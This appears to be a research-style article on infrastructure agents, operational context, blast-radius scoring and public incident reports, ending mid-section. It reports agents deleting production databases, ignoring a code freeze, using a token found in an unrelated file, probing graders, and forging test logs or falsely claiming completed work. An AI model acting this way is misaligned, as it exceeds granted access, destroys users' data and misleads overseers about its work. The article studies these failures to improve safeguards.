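# Giving infrastructure agents awareness of operational context and blast radius

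## What an infrastructure agent needs to know before it acts

An infrastructure agent is a language model with tools that can change running computer systems, including servers, databases, networks and software deployments. Companies have begun to give these agents work that on-call engineers used to do by hand, such as reading alerts, finding out what broke, restarting a service or rolling back a bad release. The commands are mostly ordinary, but whether one is safe at a given moment depends on facts that the command doesn't contain, such as which other services rely on the machine or whether the company is in its busiest hour of the year. These facts are the action's *operational context*. The action's *blast radius* is the set of services, data and users it could harm, and an agent without the context has no good way to estimate it.

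### From an alert to a changed system

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells one of the better-documented agents, AWS Ops Agent (until recently AWS DevOps Agent). InfoQ (2026) covered its general release in April. AWS describes the usual course of its work. An alert or a support ticket starts an investigation. The agent compares telemetry, meaning the measurements and logs that running systems emit, with recent code changes and deployments, and then writes a mitigation plan: what to do, how to check that it worked, how to revert it. Until late August 2026 the agent could not carry out such a plan on a customer's AWS resources. AWS's *What's new* page dates the change to August 25, when operators gained the option of telling the agent to create or modify resources, a power that stays off until the customer enables it. Microsoft's rival, Azure SRE Agent, has a wide reach too: according to Microsoft,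 it can run any action that Azure's command line offers. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the trade of keeping online services up.)

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for network and IT operations, orders these systems from assistants that only read and summarize, through systems that suggest diagnoses and systems that draft and check configuration changes, to controllers that keep applying changes and verifying the results. The survey found fairly strong evidence for reading and diagnosis, but much thinner evidence as agents approach execution. This gap matters because severe failures cluster in tasks that change something, as *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found for coding assistants.

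Every agent that uses tools runs in a loop. A program sends the model text containing standing instructions, the alert and the results of earlier steps. The model replies with a proposed command, such as "restart this database". The program runs the command with whatever credentials the organisation has granted, adds the output to the text and calls the model again, until the model signals that the job is finished or time runs out. The model can therefore take facts about the current situation into account only if they are in that text. Other software can intervene after the model proposes a command and before the program runs it.

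*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this loop. It wakes an agent every two minutes to look after a live test application while faults keep arriving. The agent has 19 tools. Ten read alerts, logs, metrics, source code and a map of which service calls which. One files incident reports, and the other eight patch, build, restart, scale, roll back or reconfigure services. No tool returns a service's importance, a calendar of forbidden dates or the business's plans for the day. The omission is reasonable for a test application, which has no customers, but an agent in a real company probably also sees plenty of telemetry by default and very little about what the monitored services are for.

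Agents also tend to skip work when they can't see that it will be checked. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 pairings of model and agent software full administrator rights on 12 infrastructure tasks. The agents saw the requested operation but none of the grading scripts. They passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and only 38.9% of those on cleanup. Destruction was rare. A reviewing model flagged 27 of 16,511 recorded commands, and some of those were attempts to probe the grader. Leftover debris is less serious than an outage in someone else's service, but Gao and colleagues point out that an agent can meet its immediate objective while widening the blast radius, and that benchmark prompts seldom include real operational constraints.

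### A shop, a sale and a slow database

Take an online shop with four parts. An inventory database holds the stock count of every product. An inventory service reads that database. Checkout calls the inventory service before it accepts an order, to make sure the goods exist. An email-receipt service picks up completed orders from checkout and mails the customer a receipt. A *dependency graph* is a map of which services rely on which others, and its arrows are useless unless one states which way they point. Here each arrow runs from a service to the thing it relies on:

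email receipts → checkout → inventory service → inventory database

Failures spread in the opposite direction to the arrows, from a component to whatever depends on it. If the database stops, the inventory service can't read from it, checkout can't confirm stock, and no new orders reach the receipt service. If the receipt service stops, the shop can keep selling, but customers get their receipts late.

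On the afternoon of the shop's biggest sale, queries to the inventory database slow down and an alert fires. The agent reads the logs, concludes that stuck connections are to blame, and proposes restarting the database, which will take about a minute. Based on the telemetry alone, the proposal is sensible.

The agent may be aimed at the wrong machine. Most companies run at least two copies of a system, *production*, which serves real customers, and *staging*, where engineers rehearse changes, usually on test data. If the slow database is the staging copy, the agent should restart it. If it is the production copy, the rest of this section applies. The agent can identify its target from account names, resource tags, configuration files and the credentials themselves, but these can conflict. A database called "inventory-db" may exist in both environments, and the agent cannot tell from the name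 which one its password opens. AWS re:Post's *Tagging AWS resources for DevOps Agent* advises customers to tag every resource with a service name, because an agent without consistent tags sees a flat list and has to work out the grouping for itself.

*Service criticality* is a rating of how much harm follows if a service fails. Larger organisations keep it in a service record, an entry in a service catalogue or configuration management database (CMDB) that also names the service's owner and known dependencies. The catalogue is a separate application with its own login, and nothing in a running database reveals its rating. A server full of old survey replies can produce the same graphs as a server the whole shop depends on. With access to the ratings, the agent could restart the receipt service without approval but would ask a person before restarting the inventory database.

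Ratings can be wrong, though. Suppose the owning team rated the database "medium" years ago, when only the warehouse used it. The agent would then be allowed to restart it, and only the *dependencies* would reveal the problem. Information about these is scattered across configuration files, architecture diagrams and records of network traffic. The agent is unlikely to notice that checkout depends on the database, because checkout reaches it only through the inventory service, and the database's logs show only that service. An agent that had the full chain could look for a way to keep checkout working, perhaps by pointing the inventory service at a replica (a synchronized second copy) during the one-minute restart.

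The agent also needs to know about any *change freeze*, a period in which changes to live systems need special permission or are not allowed at all. Retailers commonly declare one around a big sale. The dates are recorded in a ticketing system, on a wiki page or in an email to all staff, and the database will still accept a restart command during a freeze unless someone has connected it to the calendar. During a freeze, the agent should hand the decision to whoever can grant an exception, which is called *escalation*. Microsoft notes that many teams have its agent send findings to a ticketing system instead of acting on them, especially where change management processes apply. Even when a freeze is well publicized, its scope can be unclear, since some freezes cover only new releases and it is not obvious that a restart counts as a change.

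*Business timing* is harder, because much of it never enters a technical system. The marketing team has the sale's closing time in a spreadsheet, the finance team has its month-end dates, and a television advert may be mentioned only in a single chat message. Traffic graphs show the agent that load is high now, but not that the sale ends at midnight, after which a restart would do little harm. If the slowness is bearable, the agent should wait. If the database is close to collapse, a planned minute of downtime in the afternoon is better than an unplanned half hour in the evening peak. A blanket rule of "never touch production during a sale" is too crude, partly because more context sometimes gives the agent a reason to act.

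*Work already in progress* may be causing the alert. Say an engineer is converting the stock table to a new format, and the conversion is slowing everything down but will finish in ten minutes. A restart would kill it and perhaps force a second attempt. The right action is to do nothing, or to send the engineer a message. Telemetry shows the load but not the reason for it, which may be recorded in deployment pipelines, incident channels or handover notes, or sometimes visible only in a colleague's open terminal window. Alerts are ambiguous even without human activity. In SRE-Marathon, where about six faults are active at once, between 39% and 76% of alerts, depending on the application, could belong to more than one fault. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a further danger, that two people or programs may update the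 same resource at once through different interfaces. AWS's customer guidance, *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes*, recommends making data about changes visible to the owners of other systems, to speed up diagnosis when a change fails.

That leaves *reversibility*, how fully and quickly someone can undo the action. It depends on backups, rollback plans and the fine print of the cloud provider's documentation, and is hard to judge from the wording of a command. In an example from Yang and colleagues, switching an Azure virtual machine from "standard" to "spot" (a cheaper type that the provider may reclaim) can easily look like a change to one setting that leaves the machine running, but Azure has to destroy the machine and create a new one. In the shop, the database will come back after the restart, but the orders that failed in the meantime may be lost. If the agent can close the stuck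 connections one at a time, it should probably try that first, because doing so harms fewer customers if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a similar general rule, which is to authorize agents in advance for known, low-risk, reversible actions and escalate whatever is high-impact, uncertain or irreversible. The rule is sound, but an agent can apply it to the restart only if it already has most of the facts above.

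A post from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) reports that senior engineers at a gathering in Bengaluru kept raising the same complaint. Code, infrastructure state and live signals each have good tools, but operational knowledge sat in a few engineers' heads and in outdated runbooks (written procedures). The post describes a stale runbook as arguably worse than none, because it encourages confident but wrong action. This is one practitioner's account of a day of conversations, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. It is consistent with Bilal and colleagues' description of important context scattered over work orders, manuals, commit messages and handover notes.

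### Telling, asking and enforcing

An organisation can use these facts at different points in the loop. *Context injection* means putting them where the model reads them, most simply in the prompt. AWS customers can do this with instruction files and with "skills", which are reusable packages of runbooks and house rules. The shop's engineers might write "inventory-db serves checkout; sale until midnight; no restarts without approval". This takes a minute and works for anything a person can put in a sentence, including the television advert. But the note becomes outdated if the sale is extended, and nothing forces the model to follow it. AWS, which is promoting its own product, argues that a language model without operational context can give only generic suggestions. Even if that is right, better suggestions don't necessarily lead to safer actions.

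The other form of context injection is a tool that the model can query. AWS's *What is a DevOps Agent Topology?* describes a map of resources that users can question in chat, for example "What resources are affected by this alarm?" A query returns fresher facts than a prompt written last week, but the agent has to make the query and then act on the answer. All the methods that Tian and colleagues tested had access to the service map. One of them, a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, still directed 35% of its interventions at services outside the incident's affected scope when it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and 22% on Kimi K2.5. Several other methods directed none outside it. Access to a map therefore does not guarantee that an agent will stay within the affected scope. The runs cost under $8 each, and Tian and colleagues did not repeat them without the map, so the figures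 cannot show how much it helped.

A *gate* is a check outside the model, between proposal and execution, that lets an action run, blocks it or sends it to a person. Its decision holds even if the model's reasoning leaves out the grounds for it or contradicts them. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested AWS's gate. The agent's account role was very broad, but each change still needed a click on "Approve", and the credentials issued afterwards covered only that operation. A repair to a network route succeeded, but a proposed firewall change failed because it wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions, even though the role allowed it. According to AWS documentation quoted by Takayama, the agent will not delete resources even when the role permits it and the operator approves.

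None of those checks takes the sale into account. A ban on deletions doesn't prevent a restart at the wrong hour, and a gate can enforce only what someone has given it, whether as a list of forbidden operations, a freeze calendar or rules in executable code (policy-as-code). Sending the decision to a person doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Microsoft recommends human approval for production incidents and autonomy for staging. Its sample approval request names the application, proposes a restart and gives the expected downtime as 30 to 60 seconds. The shop's duty engineer could approve that request without learning that checkout depends on the application. The same Microsoft page lists autonomous operation as the default for incident response plans, so a team that wants the approval step should check that it is switched on.

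The routes can also be combined. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system that gives the model the dependency graph and then has a separate verifier examine each action the model proposes. Where an organisation with limited engineering time should put most of its effort depends on whether knowing more changes what the agent does, or whether something outside the agent must enforce the limit. Telling a model about the sale takes little work, and if that reliably prevents the restart, much of the enforcement machinery becomes unnecessary. The way to find out is to give the same model the same task and tools, with and without the facts, and count the harmful actions. Testing a gate also requires counting the useful repairs it blocked or delayed, because sometimes the database does need the restart.

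## Incident reports and incident counts

Since mid-2025, developers, companies and reporters have published many accounts of agents that deleted a live database or took a service offline during ordinary work. These accounts show how such failures happen but are a poor guide to how often. Each is worth examining for what information the agent had, what its credentials let it do, and what limited or worsened the damage.

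The answers suggest three mechanisms. Sometimes the agent lacks a fact it needs, and sometimes it acts against a fact or plain instruction it has. In other cases, its credentials reach well beyond its task, so a small mistake can destroy something large. Context injection is an obvious remedy for missing facts but a doubtful one for ignored instructions, and it does not limit what the agent's credentials allow.

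### Production taken for a test copy

In late July 2026 a developer had Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, repair the schema (the definition of tables and columns) of a personal project's database. The project used Prisma, a tool that manages schema changes. To plan a change, Prisma often needs a *shadow database*, a disposable database in which it replays every past change to work out what the real one should look like. According to Prisma, the tool usually creates and deletes the shadow database itself, but hosting companies often don't allow this, so users supply one. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, which dates the event to July 28, the agent ran the command "migrate diff" and gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database. Prisma treated the live database as disposable and dropped all 22 tables.

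The developer had granted the agent access to production, and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. In a Reddit post that is more complaint than analysis, the developer wrote that weaker models had worked on the project without wiping the database, and that this one wiped it within ten minutes. The case looks like one of missing context, because the error was entirely about which database the address belonged to. But a configuration file may have labelled the address as production, in which case the agent had that information and didn't use it.

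Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes a check that Prisma already had against very similar deletions. It detects when a popular AI agent is running the tool and blocks "migrate reset" unless the user gives explicit permission. But the July deletion went through "migrate diff", whose name suggests a harmless comparison. A list of dangerous commands doesn't protect against a command that is dangerous only when run on the wrong target. Prisma's newer design removes the shadow database, and its update command can carry out only the deletions listed in the plan.

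The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live site in much the same way. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a new website when a small setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which resources were real and which were safe to delete. It was supposed to clean up duplicates but instead erased the production network, services and a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support, and wrote that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

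Outdated information can also cause harm, even when the agent can't change anything itself. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that locked customers out of checkout. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The extent of AI's role is in dispute. The Financial Times saw an internal document that named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and a later version without that reference. Even on Amazon's account, the engineer who stood between the agent and the live system didn't catch the error. Amazon also said, in a statement that Nolan quotes, that its systems had allowed the mistake "to have broader impact than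 it should have", which means the blast radius was too large whoever made the mistake.

### A freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that the agent later apologized for a "catastrophic failure on my part." In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Alif Al Hasan and Sumon Biswas add that the agent had run unauthorized commands. They take the incident as a sign that such failures come partly from an inability to follow instructions and reason about operational context, not from incompetence alone.

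This is the clearest of the cases in which an agent had the context but didn't act on it. The user had declared the freeze, so missing information is an unlikely explanation. But nothing enforced the freeze. The agent's credentials still worked, and the database accepted a command that a freeze rule written as code could have rejected. The agent's access was probably also too wide, since it is hard to see what task would require the right to delete live data during a freeze.

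One failure of this kind doesn't prove that telling agents about freezes is useless, because news stories don't cover the deletions an instruction prevented. An agent may also fail to follow an instruction because the model no longer has it. In a long session, the program that runs the agent may shorten or drop older messages, including an early instruction. To the user, this looks the same as a model disregarding an instruction it still has. The program can address the loss by restating the instruction before every action, but a model that disregards the instruction may disregard the reminder too.

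In a case from Al Hasan and Biswas's collection, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service running on Cloudflare Workers, a platform for small web programs, and told it to add new code without modifying anything that already existed. The agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It also added a software library without checking whether the library would run on that platform. The library was incompatible, and production crashed until the developer rolled the change back. Following the instruction strictly would have prevented the configuration edit but not the crash, because the instruction allowed the agent to add a library.

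### The dispute over Kiro

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to check their spending, went down in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and reported that the outage lasted about 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". It also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

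Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited, saying it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the involvement of AI was a coincidence. The newspaper's sources also linked a second outage to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon initially said that this outage had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and then that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false".

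The two accounts of the December outage are more compatible than their tone suggests. The misconfigured role explains why the deletion could go through, but not why anyone or anything proposed deleting a working environment. In its statement, Amazon does not say whether Kiro did. An engineer with the same excessive role might have used it for years without deleting anything. But if the role had been configured correctly, a bad plan from Kiro would have failed or gone to a second person. Amazon therefore seems right about where to put the fix, but is less convincing when it calls Kiro's involvement a coincidence.

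After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and trained its staff. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with a simple user error. The changes seem weak evidence either way, because a company would sensibly add peer review whether a person or an agent had misused the role. It is harder to tell what information Kiro had. If nothing in its instructions identified the environment as one customers were using, deleting and recreating it was a reasonable way to get a clean start. Amazon's internal review of the outage probably contains the answer.

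### A staging task that reached production

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, an agent working on a routine task in its staging environment deleted the company's production database. The founder, Crane, describes the sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor, hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, the unit of disk storage in which the hosting company, Railway, keeps a database. To do this it needed an API token, a password that lets a program send commands to a service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realizing that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request. Railway's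 system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

All three mechanisms seem to have contributed. The agent apparently had no information that the volume held production data. It had a rule against destructive commands, but the wording it later quoted forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on source code history. Deleting a storage volume violates the intent of that rule, though arguably not its wording. The token also granted far more access than the staging task required.

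When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn’t give it access, it found it", Information Age reports. That is a fair description, but it makes little difference to the risk, because an agent that can read a file can use any password in it. An agent's real permissions are those of its role plus those of every credential it can reach, so a team that reviews only the role will underestimate the blast radius.

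A few days after the deletion, Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that the token had more access than the work required and that the API deleted the volume immediately, but disagrees about token scopes and backups. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens have no scopes, so each one effectively gives full access. Abdelwahab lists token types limited to one workspace or one project and says this token had the broadest scope available, though he concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also wrote, quoting Railway's documentation, that the company stored backups in the same volume as the data, which left PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters, whether or not the customer has set up backups,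 and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.

Crane later confirmed that Railway had recovered the data. The loss had looked permanent more than 30 hours after the deletion, but it turned out to be a long outage. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

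Railway's staff already knew that its API had no undo for deleted volumes. A customer who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but one who used the API had no grace period. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer with two volumes attached to one database used the API to remove one of them and chose the one with the production data. The customer's post, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, mentions no agent. In the parallel thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee confirmed that deletion through the API had no grace period. Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API only after the PocketOS case. The earlier deletion supports the argument that the interface was dangerous to anyone, although that customer had set out to remove a volume, while Crane's agent had not been asked to deal with volumes.

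Whether a deletion is reversible can also depend on how the agent carries it out. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped a database with a command run inside it asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply was that the two situations are very different, because Railway keeps safeguards against deleting a whole volume, which happens in Railway's own infrastructure. An agent choosing between two ways to clear a database would need to know this.

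The table sorts the four main cases. Several entries are judgments from incomplete accounts.

| Case | Needed fact absent | Context given but not followed | Access wider than the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Unlikely | Yes, the freeze | Probably |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, on Amazon's own account |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Apparently, what the volume held | In part, since the quoted rule concerns git | Yes, an account-wide token |
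| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Apparently, which database the address reached | No sign of it | In part, since the repair may have needed some access to production |

The last column shows that a narrower credential could have stopped most of these deletions without any improvement in the model. Although this column has the most entries, permissions aren't necessarily the main cause of agent failures. An agent can delete a database only if its credentials allow it, so every report of a deleted database involves a powerful credential.

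### Why a confession is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, had not read Railway's documentation, and had broken the rules it was given. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record, in writing", and several news stories about agents have relied on similar apologies.

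A model writes such an explanation as it writes everything else, by continuing the text in front of it. By then the text includes the rules, the command, the news that the data is gone and an upset user asking why. Anyone who read the same transcript could produce the same list. The model doesn't need a record of what led to the command, and often has none beyond the transcript. Asking an agent to account for a disaster is also likely to elicit contrition, whether the cause was a misread identifier, a rule that dropped out of a long session or a fault in the surrounding software.

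Some evidence suggests that agents' accounts of their own work are unreliable. Al Hasan and Biswas found 189 incidents involving false or unsupported reports. In 86 an agent claimed without evidence to have done something, in 53 it forged evidence such as a test log, and in 50 it presented flawed or unchecked work as sound. In the Cloudflare case above, the agent said that it had reverted the configuration file when it had not. In the example closest to a false confession, an agent asked about a step it had skipped said that it had relied on "visual scanning", an ability it doesn't have. Most of the 189 incidents concern whether the work was done, not why it went wrong. They also come from complaints, so we can't tell from them how often such statements are false. Al Hasan and Biswas also note that words like "deception" describe the output without implying intent.

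Parts of a confession are still useful as leads. Crane can check from the transcript that nobody asked for a deletion, and from the configuration files what the rules were. He can't check the claim that the agent "guessed", because nothing outside the model records a guess. Reasoning that the model wrote before the command would be better evidence, if the software kept it, though even that may leave out what drove the choice. The best test is to restore the same starting state, run the agent many times, and change one fact at a time. If the agent stops deleting the volume once it has a note that reads "this volume holds production data", the missing fact probably mattered.

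### Counting the failures

Al Hasan and Biswas assembled the more careful of two large collections. They started with 16,586 GitHub issues (public reports of bugs and complaints) about 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on whether each issue described a safety failure, which left 789 candidates. Al Hasan and two other annotators then read these and confirmed 547. On two test batches, the other annotators' labels matched Al Hasan's almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance).

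They rated 326 of the 547 as high or critical (176 high, 150 critical). "High" means severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work, and "critical" means immediate and irreversible harm. In one critical case that didn't involve deletion, a developer asked Claude Code to set up Azure infrastructure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without checking the size of the data or the price tiers. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

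The most common type of failure was a violated constraint or instruction, with 221 incidents (40.4%), followed by destructive operations with 134 (24.5%) and bypassed authorization with 100 (18.3%). An incident can have several labels, so these groups overlap. Al Hasan and Biswas labelled contributing factors separately. They attribute 244 incidents (44.6%) partly to a failure to give the user's instructions enough priority, and 105 (19.2%) partly to "contextual retrieval failure", in which the agent didn't retrieve the true state of the system. In one of these 105 incidents, an agent relied on eight-day-old notes, concluded that a working login system was broken, and proposed deleting and rebuilding it.

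The data can't show that ignored instructions are a bigger problem than missing facts, let alone twice as big. Users are more likely to notice and report a broken rule that they wrote than a missing fact, such as the sale or the dependency, because they may not realize that the agent needed to know it. The retrieval label also covers facts that the agent could have looked up, so it reveals little about facts that only a colleague knew. Some of the causes may rest on weak evidence, because Al Hasan and Biswas quote agents' own after-the-fact admissions to illustrate contributing factors. When they examined 15 incidents more closely, they attributed nine to faults of the model and six to faults of the software around it.

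The collection may apply only partly to infrastructure agents, because most of its examples concern source code and developers' machines, where nobody has a change freeze or a map of dependent services. Public trackers probably miss most failures inside large companies, which have little reason to post them on GitHub. The problems may also have changed since. Labels for "contextual forgetting", where an agent lost track of the state of its workspace or of earlier constraints, fell from 22 in September 2025 to five in January 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas think models that can take in longer texts may explain the fall, but the two can't confirm this because users don't consistently say which version they were using.

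The other collection comes from Cyera, a data security company. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 incident records, dated September 2023 to May 2026, from the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the OECD, safety research, the security press and discussion threads. They prompted Claude Opus 4.7 in several steps to clean the records, pick out the relevant ones and sort them into groups, then reviewed the results by hand. This produced 344 verified cases of damage relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

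The count of 188 incidents is less reliable than it looks. Halamish and Tokarev define it inconsistently, in one place as incidents that caused harm without an attacker and in another as incidents that directly involved corporate production environments. Their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents. These add up to 218, not 188 or 344, and the difference is unexplained. The largest category includes robotaxis that froze and stranded their passengers, which has little in common with an agent deleting a database. The most relevant figure for infrastructure is probably a subgroup of 65 incidents in which an agent deleted data, code or cloud resources.

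They also treat disputed claims as settled. They describe some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, contrary to Railway's account, and they retell the Kiro story without Amazon's denial. Some of this may come from the material they collected. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes both sides of the Kiro dispute, but an automatic classifier on the same entry lists AI as the main cause, so anyone who counts incidents by category will count this one as caused mainly by AI.

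Cyera sells AI Runtime Protection and Agent Guardian, and its article ends with a list of controls that companies should put in place before they use autonomous agents. This commercial interest gives it a reason to define damage broadly and emphasize growth, though many of the cases are public and can be checked. Al Hasan and Biswas have no such product to sell and explain their procedure in much more detail, so their figures deserve more weight. The two totals shouldn't be added together, because Halamish and Tokarev also draw on complaints from Claude Code's issue tracker and some incidents may be in both.

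### Why the counts don't give a rate

A company deciding whether to let an agent restart databases would like to know the chance that one such action causes harm. Call that chance *p*. The number of incidents in a collection is roughly

*N* = *A* × *p* × *r*

where *A* is the number of actions that agents took and *r* is the share of harmful actions that someone reports and the researchers then keep. Both collections supply *N* and neither supplies *A* or *r*.

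The missing numbers can greatly change the estimate of *p* from the 134 destructive operations, as two sets of invented values show. If the agents took ten million actions and every destructive one reached the collection, *p* is about 13 in a million. If they took ten billion and only one destructive action in a hundred reached it, *p* is about 1.3 in a million. Nothing in the 547 reports favours either set of values.

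The share of incidents that get reported also varies with the kind of harm. People who lose a database often post about it on Reddit or GitHub, while an unnecessary restart that slows a checkout page for a minute may not even reach the team's own incident log. This is a serious gap for infrastructure agents, because operational context is supposed to prevent this kind of brief harm to someone else's service, and these collections will contain hardly any examples of it.

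Trends have the same weakness. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, *A* was growing fast, and the count could rise even while each action was becoming safer. At Amazon, for example, managers had set a target for 80% of staff to use Kiro every week, according to Engadget. Press attention can also raise *r* in the same period.

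Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate failure probabilities per task, because they collected confirmed failures and not a sample of everything agents did. Elsewhere they are less careful, stating that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy". Their data support the narrower claim that 68.4% of *reported* failures in setup and configuration work were high or critical in severity. That figure is a share of complaints, and people are less likely to complain about mild failures.

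Incident counts also can't show whether agents make mistakes more often than people. Amazon said during the Kiro dispute that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that claim would require *p* for agents and for engineers doing similar work with similar permissions. Amazon could perhaps calculate both from its own logs, but a collection of agent failures has no data on engineers.

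Calculating a rate requires a record of every action, including the harmless ones. InfraBench recorded every command, so it could report flagged commands as a share of the total, though only for its own test tasks. Controlled tests such as UnderSpecBench also have a denominator, because the researchers decide how many times the agent runs. The researchers can also hold the task and permissions fixed while changing what the agent is told, which is impossible with incident reports.

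## Theory: calculating the blast radius of an action

A blast radius is a forecast of the harm a single action will cause, made before the action runs. An engineer who knows the system well can often make that forecast by intuition, but an agent or a gate needs a procedure it can repeat thousands of times. The usual procedure starts from the dependency graph and adds up the likely harm to each service. The arithmetic is easy, so most of the difficulty is in getting accurate inputs.

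### Adding up the services at risk

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* sets out such a procedure for a system called GuardedAct. Start from the service that the action will change. List it, together with every service within three links ("hops") of it in the dependency graph. Give each service a weight for its importance, multiply the weight by the chance that the action degrades the service, and add up the products:

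*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) · *p*(*s* | *a*)

Here *a* is the proposed action, *s* runs through the listed services, *w*(*s*) is a weight between 0 and 1, and *p*(*s* | *a*) is the chance that *s* degrades if *a* goes ahead. GuardedAct weights each service by its traffic, so a service that receives more requests counts for more.

GuardedAct estimates these chances by simulation. It builds a rough copy of the system, replays the last five minutes of telemetry, applies the action to the copy and monitors it for 60 simulated seconds. A service counts as degraded while its error rate is more than five percentage points above its level before the action, or while its p99 latency (the response time that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed) is more than 50% above its level before the action. The value of *p* is the fraction of the 60 seconds that the service spends degraded, which is strictly a share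 of time and not a probability. A service whose p99 latency is 51% higher for the whole minute also gets the same *p* as one that is completely down.

In the online shop example, the agent can either restart the inventory database or roll back a recent change to the database's settings. The numbers below are invented to show how the sum works.

| Service | Hops from the database | Weight | Restart: *p* | Restart: product | Rollback: *p* | Rollback: product |
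|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory database | 0 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Inventory service | 1 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Checkout | 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Email receipts | 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.795 | | 0.055 |

The restart makes the database unavailable for the full minute. The inventory service can answer from cached results for the first 12 seconds and then fails, checkout has trouble for half of the minute, and the receipt service is barely affected. The rollback causes only a brief interruption. The restart therefore scores about 14 times as high, so if the agent predicts that either action would fix the slow queries, it should try the rollback first.

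A score of 0.795 has no natural unit. GuardedAct labels an action low, medium or high risk by comparing its score with those from 50 past incidents, with cutoffs at the 33rd and 66th percentiles. A "low" label therefore means that the score falls in the bottom third of that set, which is reassuring only if the incidents in that third were harmless.

The total also depends on how engineers have divided up the software. For customers, the restart causes one problem, failed orders, but the sum counts it in the database, the inventory service and checkout. Splitting the inventory service into two programs that call each other would raise the score without making customers any worse off. One remedy is to give weight only to services that customers use directly, which leaves 0.255 for the restart, nearly all of it from checkout. This makes the number easier to interpret but ignores damage inside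 the company, such as a warehouse that can't look up its stock.

Doing nothing scores zero because *p* measures degradation relative to the state before the action. That score is misleading if the slow database is about to collapse. The formula has no term for the harm caused by waiting, but the agent could run the same simulator with no action and compare the two outcomes.

### Following the arrows the right way

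Each of the shop's arrows points from a service to something it relies on, so no arrow leaves the inventory database. A program that starts at the database and follows the arrows forward will find only the database and score the restart at 0.30. It will miss every service that relies on the database, because finding those requires following the arrows backward.

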